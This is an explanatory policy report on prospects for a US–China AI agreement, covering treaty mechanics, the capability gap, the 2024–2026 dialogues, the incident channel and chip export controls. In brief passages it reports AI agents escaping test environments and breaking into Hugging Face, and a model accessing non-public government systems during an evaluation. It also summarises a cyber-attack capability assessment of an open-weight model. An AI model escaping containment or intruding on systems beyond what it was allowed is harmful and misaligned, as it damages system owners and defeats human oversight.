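# A US–China agreement on AI and a UN-style treaty on digital technology: how one could be made, and what stands in the way

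## What kind of agreement is meant, and between whom

A US–China agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would be a set of rules, accepted by both governments, for building and using advanced AI. It would probably also have to cover cyber capabilities, meaning the ability to break into, spy on, disrupt or damage computer systems, because AI has become good at finding the software flaws that make such attacks possible. The idea is based on the years after 1945, when governments wrote binding rules on war, money and eventually nuclear technology, and founded permanent institutions to apply them. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the United Nations, and later the International Atomic Energy Agency, while arming against each other.

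An agreement could bind only the United States and China, or it could be a UN-style treaty open to all states, with common rules and a standing body to apply them. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a volume from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Sun Chenghao rejects a "G2" in which the two powers run AI for everyone else, but holds that no global framework can work if either of them stays out. By December 2026 the two governments had not written a treaty, but they had agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and to open a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

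### The ladder of commitments

The most limited agreement rival governments can make is to talk. In June 2021 Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin launched a US–Russian dialogue on nuclear stability that did not oblige either side to produce a result. The United States suspended it after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

A political declaration goes a step further because states commit themselves in public, though the commitment has no legal force. The classic case is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which thirty-five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, promised to respect Europe's borders and their own citizens' rights. They deliberately kept the document off the UN's register of treaties, but dissidents in Moscow and Prague still used it to demand that their governments keep their promises.

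A memorandum is usually a short working document that settles who will do what and by which technical means. Whether it is legally binding depends on its wording. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline through a 1963 memorandum, with an annex that specified the telegraph line's route and who would pay for each section.

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law, whether it is called a treaty, convention, protocol or pact. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons program for years.

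The strongest kind of agreement is a treaty with an inspecting body. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, must declare their relevant chemical plants to an organization in The Hague, which inspects them. Inspection is one kind of verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement.

The rungs are ordered by legal and institutional strength, which isn't quite the same as usefulness. The hotline memorandum achieved its modest aim, while the Biological Weapons Convention, a full treaty, failed to stop one of its founding members from developing biological weapons. States can also move up the rungs over time. The 1992 climate convention set out a general framework, and the Kyoto Protocol added numerical limits on emissions five years later.

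### Signing, ratifying and entry into force

A treaty does not bind a state just because its text is finished. A state's signature normally confirms the wording and shows that the government means to join. It binds the state at once only if the text provides for that. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these rules, a state that has signed but is not yet bound should do nothing that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

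Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty, after completing its domestic procedure. In the United States, two thirds of the senators voting must approve. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. When ratifying, a state may attach reservations that exclude or change particular obligations for itself, unless the treaty forbids them, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its main articles.

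A treaty enters into force on the date it becomes law for the states that have ratified it. Treaties among many states usually need a minimum number of ratifications first. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed 65, opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty set a harder condition by requiring 44 named states to ratify it. The United States and China both signed it in 1996, but neither has ratified it, and the US Senate voted it down in 1999. Thirty years after the signing, it is still not in force.

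In US domestic law, "treaty" covers only agreements that go to the Senate for its two-thirds vote. Presidents conclude many others as executive agreements, which can also bind the country under international law. An AI agreement with China could therefore be a treaty in the international sense without the Senate voting on it as one.

### Five technical terms

An AI model is a program that learns from examples how to do a task, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time. That level rises, so a model can be at the frontier in spring and well behind it by winter.

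A trained model is made up of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which are adjusted during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, whether or not its developer approves.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Companies and governments can then customize the model and run it on their own systems, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) explained when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI was about to release its Kimi K3 model with open weights. The developer cannot recall the copies.

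Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It gives a rough idea of how capable a model is likely to be, and it depends on how many chips a developer has and how long they run.

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once, as training and running a model require. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, can perform at most about a million billion operations a second. Ten thousand of them running at full speed for a hundred days would perform a little under 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

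### The rivalry at the end of 2026

China's government made AI a national aim in July 2017, with a plan to lead the world in it by 2030. The US government had published a research strategy in 2016, and in February 2019 a presidential order made American leadership in AI official policy. By then Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer had warned the United States in *Wired* against waging an "AI cold war". Since October 2022 the American government has used export controls, rules that ban or license the sale of sensitive goods abroad, to keep the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them out of China. Xiao Qian, in the Tsinghua volume, complains that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates policy debate in Washington, though Beijing's own 2030 target is hard to read as anything but a goal in a race.

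The United States leads in AI models, but people disagree about how far. In the summer of 2026, the German broadcaster DW said China had gone from as much as five years behind to a few months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds on its own index that American developers have built every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

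Estimates of the gap between the top American and Chinese models shifted considerably during 2026. In the spring, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) said the gap had "closed almost completely". At about the same time, CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, compared models on nine tests in fields from mathematics to software engineering and put V4, the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, about eight months behind. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out and ranked third in the world on one widely used comparison. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that it had dropped to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News that the gap was "narrow and fragile".

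The two autumn estimates can both be right because they measure different things. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In November Dan Wang's *America and China*, an essay in the Hoover Institution's magazine Freedom Frequency, gave the American laboratories a lead of six to nine months. China Daily's percentage compares how well models perform at one moment, and results tend to bunch together near the top of a test. Wang's figure measures how long ago an American model could do what a Chinese one does now. China Daily is a state newspaper with an obvious reason to prefer a small gap, but Wang's essay is also a call for Americans to pull ahead. At the low end, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a four-month estimate by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox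 browser. Six to nine months seems the safest single answer for general ability, since it fits both CAISI's measurement and Epoch AI's average.

The gap between models can be wider in a particular skill than in general ability, and cyber capability is a skill that would matter to an agreement. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the American center and Britain's AI Security Institute gave models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser, and asked them to turn each flaw into a working attack. The best models managed to run code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on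 average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, which ran with their safeguards switched off.

Still, Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its own safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform against well-guarded targets. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it a way in. That ability is notable in an open-weight model, since anyone with suitable computers can run it.

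The American advantage is much larger in chips. Wang says the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity and thinks the gap is still growing. He expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the ratio at nine to one and calls it a lead of several years. The advantage depends partly on foreign companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced chips that American firms design, using machines from the Dutch company ASML.

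Money matters as well as export controls. Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025. China's strength is electricity. By Wang's figures, it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, ten times the American total, so its data centers have enough power.

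China has a seventh or a ninth of the US's computing capacity but is only months behind in models, partly because extra chips speed up research less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast. Chinese engineers have also found ways to use limited computing power more efficiently, and some Chinese companies have trained models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a practice called distillation. The capacity gap would matter more once the models exist, because a country with nine times the chips can run roughly nine times as many copies.

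The short gap in models is probably the more important of the two for an agreement. If the United States restricted its frontier models and China did not, Chinese companies could be building comparable ones within a year or so. American rules alone would therefore delay such models only for a limited time, and since the leading developers are American, Chinese rules would not cover them.

### Dangers that both sides face

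Despite rivalry on this scale, the two governments could still reach an agreement if they share a fear. Experts from Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019, and Xiao Qian reports that many specialists on both sides have similar worries.

Criminals and terrorists could use AI to attack computer systems or make biological weapons, giving small groups abilities that once required an advanced state laboratory. One country's armed forces could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI systems for a deliberate attack and retaliate. People could also lose control of AI systems. Parrack recounts a small-scale case from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download.

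## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on the dangers of AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. By December 2026 they had agreed on a principle for nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue and a warning line for AI incidents. Most of these agreements consist of a few sentences that each government published separately, so the wording and the differences between the two accounts matter.

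### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the Geneva talks six months earlier, at a summit in California. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology policy, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, the head of North American affairs at the Foreign Ministry, led the Chinese one. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and complained about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology companies and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for global rules. The delegations issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round.

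Sun (2026) writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that the Geneva meeting made AI a "standing item" in talks between the governments. That seems overstated, because they didn't hold another AI session for more than two years. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, calls the gap a freeze in its newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). Neither government seems to have given a public reason. The most likely reason is that China wanted relief from the US chip controls, which the Americans regarded as a security measure and would not negotiate over. Biden also had only eight months left in office after the Geneva meeting.

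Before Biden left office, he and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, in nearly the same words, and added that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The commitment was brief and non-binding, and the presidents signed no joint document, although China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, calls it a joint statement. Barack Obama and Xi also used parallel announcements for their 2015 accord on commercial hacking. Such announcements let governments commit themselves in public without creating a treaty.

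The Lima principle is also narrow, covering the decision to use a nuclear weapon but not the steps that lead up to it. An AI system could still sort the signals from radars and satellites, conclude that an attack had begun and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to accept or refuse. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He proposes that the two countries divide the process into stages, identify the risks at each one and agree on red lines. Checking compliance would be very hard, since neither military will let the other examine its launch procedures. Lima is still the clearest commitment on military AI so far, because both governments endorsed the same content.

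### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and by Sun's account both sides said afterwards that they would continue to cooperate on AI. They did not agree to resume official talks until their Beijing summit of 13–15 May 2026. The Chinese account of that agreement gave little detail. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between the two governments.

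Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the American side on most of these issues, counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, according to Concordia AI. He expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China confirmed neither the aim nor the timing. Some websites have reported that the two countries signed an AI "safety pact" in May or reached an accord in February, but the official record for those months contains only the agreement to talk.

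The talks began about 18 weeks later, on 20 September, when Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a short report on trade, has one sentence on AI, at the end. Four days after the meeting, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

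The two countries have held at least one meeting of the AI dialogue, led by their senior trade negotiators, Bessent and He Lifeng. This gives AI the attention of officials with direct access to their presidents. But a tariff dispute could also interrupt the AI talks, and neither man runs the armed forces whose systems might cause a crisis.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House recorded the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's government published its own version the next day, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted the AI passages from both. The passages match closely, and both announce a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents.

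The American and Chinese accounts differ in two ways. The White House expected the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text says "in November". The Americans called the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese called it the AI Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House claimed both sides had agreed to use the new term. Chinese officials have continued to say "AI".

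Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" (SI) for a future system that far exceeds humans at nearly everything. Under that definition, an undertaking about "SI incidents" would not apply to any of the accidents described so far. The White House evidently means AI more broadly, but the drafters of a treaty would need to write that meaning into the text, because a treaty's definitions decide what it covers.

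China's Foreign Ministry also announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis prevention and crisis communication between their militaries. The ministry's one-page statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Both governments said they would speed up work on military crisis communication, but agreeing to sign a memorandum does not settle what it will contain.

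The planned memorandum could help in an AI accident, though it isn't specifically about AI. If an autonomous Chinese drone turned toward an American ship, the ship's commanders would want to know whether anyone had ordered it to. Existing military lines have a mixed record, however. The two defense ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the defense chiefs.

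### How the incident channel would work

The incident channel is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed on, because a prompt warning could keep one side from mistaking the other's AI accident for an attack. Xiao Qian proposed such a mechanism in a May 2026 essay that Concordia AI summarized.

In practice, a warning would have to pass through several people. A company or a government agency would notice that one of its models had done something dangerous. A company would have to tell its government, where someone would decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. An official would then contact the other government, where someone would have to receive the message, judge whether to believe it and pass it on to the people who might otherwise retaliate.

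The governments have published no rules for any of these steps. The day after the summit, Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to report. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. The 1963 memorandum on the Washington–Moscow hotline gave far more practical detail.

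An incident in June 2026 shows why the threshold is difficult. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington might not have thought the incident worth a call, because the harm was minor. But Beijing would have seen an American company's software inside a government system, which is the sort of event the channel is for.

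Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. This would miss some incidents involving open-weight models. If criminals in a third country used Kimi K3 to attack an American hospital, the model's Chinese developer might not know about it, and China's government would then have nothing to report.

The line also doesn't ensure that either government will believe the other. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that the two countries lack a common understanding of how to respond to an incident, so one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack. A suspicious recipient might think the warning was a cover story. The sender also has a reason to stay silent, because an honest report reveals to a rival which systems are failing. Kyle Chan, the Brookings fellow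 who testified to Congress in April, suggests starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information. These could at least give the officials on each side some practice before an emergency.

As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel is operating.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what the United States wanted from the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

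Those topics are much more specific than the September texts, and an exchange on testing would be useful groundwork for any later rules. But they were American expectations, so the speech did not commit China to anything. The Treasury released it as remarks prepared for delivery, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), and China's public summary of the dialogue had not listed these subjects. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

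Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's security risks and always keep AI under human control. Trump called for more cooperation in several areas, including "super intelligence". Xinhua reported that the two sides had agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but it mentioned no agreement on military AI.

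The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

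The first of these versions would apply to a warship's automatic gun firing at an incoming missile, when a human may have only seconds to react. The others probably would not, since a single defensive shot is hardly a major operation. It is also unclear whether human involvement means approving every target or merely launching a swarm of drones in the morning and letting it choose targets for the rest of the day. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

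Xi's remark is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it, because Xi was speaking about AI in general and about what the two countries ought to do. If Bessent is right, the Shenzhen understanding is much broader than the Lima one, which concerns only nuclear weapons. However, the evidence for it is weaker. Beijing could remove most of the doubt by publishing the same sentence.

Reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen have even less support. The phrase, used in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), comes from Trump's interview with NBC. He said it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition". Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention such an agreement, and Bessent's reported remarks do not list any guardrails. On the same day, Trump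 said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. The record supports, at most, the claim that both presidents like the idea of some limits.

### The declaration with Putin

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen later that day, and the three issued a "peace declaration". According to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on in 1985. They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons but gave no date. They also supported reform of the United Nations, larger fuel supplies and immunity for state officials in international courts.

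The declaration doesn't mention the wars in Ukraine or Iran, or negotiations to reduce nuclear arsenals, which Trump has long wanted and China has consistently refused. None of its reported commitments concerns AI. That looks like a missed opportunity. Sun had suggested in May that China and the United States persuade Russia and other nuclear powers to adopt the Lima principle, which is short enough to state in one sentence, and the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers were in the same room.

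It would not have been legally binding there either. Putin said after the meeting that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. But China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would continue to coordinate at working level, so officials could use the promised nuclear dialogue to raise the use of AI in command systems.

### What remains open before Miami

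The November round of the AI dialogue is the first test of whether the two governments keep to their September timetable. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that they had not announced a separate date for it, and by early December neither appeared to have announced that it had taken place or who had led the delegations. They may have counted the Shenzhen summit as the November round, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. If so, they published no result beyond the remarks already described.

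Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, the proposed tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce appear to be left for that meeting. Neither government has publicly put an AI agreement on the agenda. The most useful small step in Miami would probably be a document for the incident channel that names the offices at each end and gives examples of what to report.

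The table places each item on the ladder of commitments. Nothing so far has reached the level of a treaty.

| Item | Place on the ladder | Could anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Talks | Yes, they took place |
| Lima principle on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Political declaration, in parallel accounts | No, launch procedures are secret |
| Beijing agreement to talk, May 2026 | Agreement to hold talks | Yes, a first session followed in September |
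| Super Intelligence Dialogue, September 2026 | Talks | Partly; neither side has confirmed the November round |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Political declaration; a memorandum could follow | Test messages could show that the line works, but not that a side reports every incident |
| Military crisis memorandum, September 2026 | Promise to sign a memorandum | The signing, yes; compliance would depend on the text |
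| Exchange on model testing, November 2026 | Below the ladder: an American expectation | Only if the two sides publish what they exchange |
| Humans in major military decisions, November 2026 | Below a political declaration: only the American side has reported it | No, and the terms have no agreed meaning |
| Declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin, November 2026 | Political declaration | Only whether the promised nuclear dialogue begins |

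## Why the two governments hold back

Washington and Beijing have gone no further than talks and declarations mainly because each expects to lose more by holding back alone than by racing. They also distrust each other and disagree about who should write the rules. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also proclaimed AI's value in global competition, which makes it very hard for them to act together.

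### The wish to keep or close a lead

"Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in Ireland in September 2026, according to ABC News. His administration had already subtitled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, sees this as a break with the Biden years, when officials treated AI as a race that the United States could lead but that had no finish line, which left them a reason to work on shared dangers. Xi has told China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, though Werbach thinks Chinese leaders see it more as a means to economic growth than as a race with a finish line.

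The US lead in AI also makes it hard to find a limit that suits both sides. Washington would dislike a cap on model capabilities because it would let China catch up. A limit on the speed of progress would preserve the gap, so Beijing would have to agree to stay behind.

The London institute Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by international agreement, because it can regulate the industry at home whenever it chooses. But domestic regulation would cover only the dangers from American models, because American law does not bind the Chinese developers close behind. Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, called in September for companies to slow down, but also warned that Chinese firms might eventually pull ahead. An agreement with China would address that worry most directly, and the United States would probably get better terms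 while it still has a lead.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a shared danger may not be enough to produce restraint. Suppose that each government either restrains its AI developers or lets them race. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. If either or both race, there is also a probability p of a disaster that lowers each government's payoff by 10.

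| A government's expected payoff | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 3 | 1 − 10p |
| It races | 4 − 10p | 2 − 10p |

Let x be the chance that the rival restrains itself. On average, restraint is worth 3x + (1 − x)(1 − 10p), and racing is worth x(4 − 10p) + (1 − x)(2 − 10p). The first value minus the second is 10px − 1, so restraint is the better choice only when 10px is greater than 1.

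The formula is simple because racing gains a government one point whatever its rival does. Racing adds to the danger only if the rival would have restrained, because a racing rival already creates the danger. With p = 0.2, x must exceed one half, so a government should restrain if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. At p = 0.1 or less, a government never gains by restraining. Yet at p = 0.1, two governments that race get 1 point each, whereas they would get 3 each if both restrained.

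An agreement can therefore fail because each side expects the other to cheat, or because one of them thinks disaster is unlikely. Inspections help only with the first problem. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump has called the existential threat from AI a "hoax". Someone who thinks disaster is that unlikely would not find restraint worthwhile even if inspections were perfect.

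The example assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If one racer brought a 15 percent risk of disaster and two brought 30 percent, restraint would be the better choice for each government whatever its rival did. The example also lets the governments choose only once. Real governments can respond to each other's moves for years, which usually makes cooperation easier. Both governments have the same payoffs in the example, although the United States is ahead, and other countries are left out. A treaty could also change the payoffs by penalizing whoever races.

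### Export controls on chips

The American government loosened its chip controls in January 2026 and tightened them again in May. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls, and its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips. In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that they still needed licenses to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even when those companies operated abroad.

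The larger change came on 16 November, the day Trump set off for the Shenzhen summit. Chinese companies had been renting chips in data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand and training their models there over the internet, so no restricted chip had to enter China. A new rule limits exports to such data centers, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). It also requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain US licenses for advanced chips, because American officials see a high risk that the chips will be diverted to China. The rule exempts systems for online shops and social media.

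The stated aim of the Commerce Department's 132-page rule is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models, Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Data centers and exporters must check who owns or controls their customers. The department issued the rule without the usual public comment period and gave companies with pending sales 90 days to obtain licenses.

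China objected the next day. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xi still met Trump two days later. American officials had prepared for a response. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) described divisions inside the administration over how to regulate chip sales.

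The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Commerce Department's statement. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side in the AI dialogue. To Beijing, it must look as though the officials proposing cooperation on AI safety are also trying to slow Chinese AI. If they ask for mutual restraint, Beijing could easily see the request as an attempt to get China to agree to slow down further.

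The controls could also help an agreement, because easing them is one of the few things Washington can offer that China wants. The January change shows that the policy can be revised. But trading chips for restraint would be riskier for the United States, which could not take back the chips if China broke its promise. The offer will also lose value as Chinese chips improve. It is already worth less than it appears, since billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached data centers used by Chinese AI companies before the November rule, according to Reuters.

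### The dispute over copied models

On 8 September 2026, about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which doesn't require the other model's weights. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

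In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

How much Chinese developers rely on distillation matters for an agreement. If they depend mainly on the outputs of American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, and Washington could restrain its own companies with less fear of losing the lead. If distillation helps them only a little, they could carry on without it. The Americans have a reason to exaggerate its role, since it is more comfortable to blame a shrinking lead on theft than on good Chinese engineering, and the public evidence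 doesn't settle the question.

The two countries have also begun to shut out each other's AI models. In October the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's Commerce Ministry protested that the country keeps its AI "safe, controllable, and reliable", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities had already told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that they said allowed American surveillance. MacCarthy argues that only a shared system for testing models before release can keep these bans from spreading, because neither government will allow models it believes are unsafe. Such tests would help with hidden dangers in a model, but they would not resolve the dispute over how its developer trained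 it.

### Secrecy and military uses

An agreement on frontier models would have to cover systems that both countries guard closely, and an inspection that went wrong would leak the technology it was meant to control. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept outside access to model weights and training processes, and that this makes enforceable agreements politically untenable for now. It doesn't make the same point about the United States, but American companies would be unlikely to give their weights to Chinese inspectors either.

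Agreement on military uses is harder still, because governments want some of the same capabilities they fear. Werbach doubts that either country would give up its ability to launch cyberattacks through unknown software flaws, use AI to persuade people to become spies, or disrupt an enemy's AI. According to Fudan University (2026), China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military AI had become an "irreversible trend", but also stressed the need to prevent risks. That position is compatible with rules on how armed forces use AI, but hard to reconcile with a ban.

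Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to some agreements than to others. The governments could promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, or to warn each other of accidents, without giving each other access to their laboratories. To check a limit on the size of training runs, inspectors might need to see chips and electricity use but not model weights. The more an agreement depends on what a model can do, the more someone will have to examine the model itself.

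### Taiwan

A crisis over Taiwan could end cooperation on AI even if both sides were keeping their promises. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, while the United States sells it weapons. Beijing canceled several military meetings and suspended climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. It suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting on AI, because of American arms sales to the island.

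Taiwan also makes most of the advanced chips behind the American lead, and a war over the island is the conflict both militaries most need to prepare for. Each would consider how much any limit on military AI would weaken it in such a war.

But rivals have sometimes kept arms control separate from a conflict. In May 1972 Richard Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbors. The Soviet Union was North Vietnam's main arms supplier, yet Leonid Brezhnev received Nixon in Moscow two weeks later and signed two agreements limiting nuclear forces. An AI agreement has a better chance of surviving a Taiwan crisis if neither side can easily suspend it to punish the other. That is a reason to run the incident channel through technical officials instead of tying it to summits and trade talks.

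### Open-weight models and private owners

China would be reluctant to give up its strength in open weights. By July 2026, Chinese open models accounted for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, according to an analyst whom MacCarthy cites. Airbnb reportedly uses one from Alibaba for customer service. A treaty restricting the release of weights would take away much of this reach.

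Beijing's view may be changing, though. In November 2025 Werbach saw the two governments converging on support for open weights. Eight months later, MacCarthy reported that China was moving toward keeping its most capable models closed, partly because its leaders feared that the United States could use them against Chinese networks. Moonshot then released Kimi K3 with open weights, so the change was far from complete. But if China closes its strongest models for its own security, a treaty would only have to commit it to continuing that policy.

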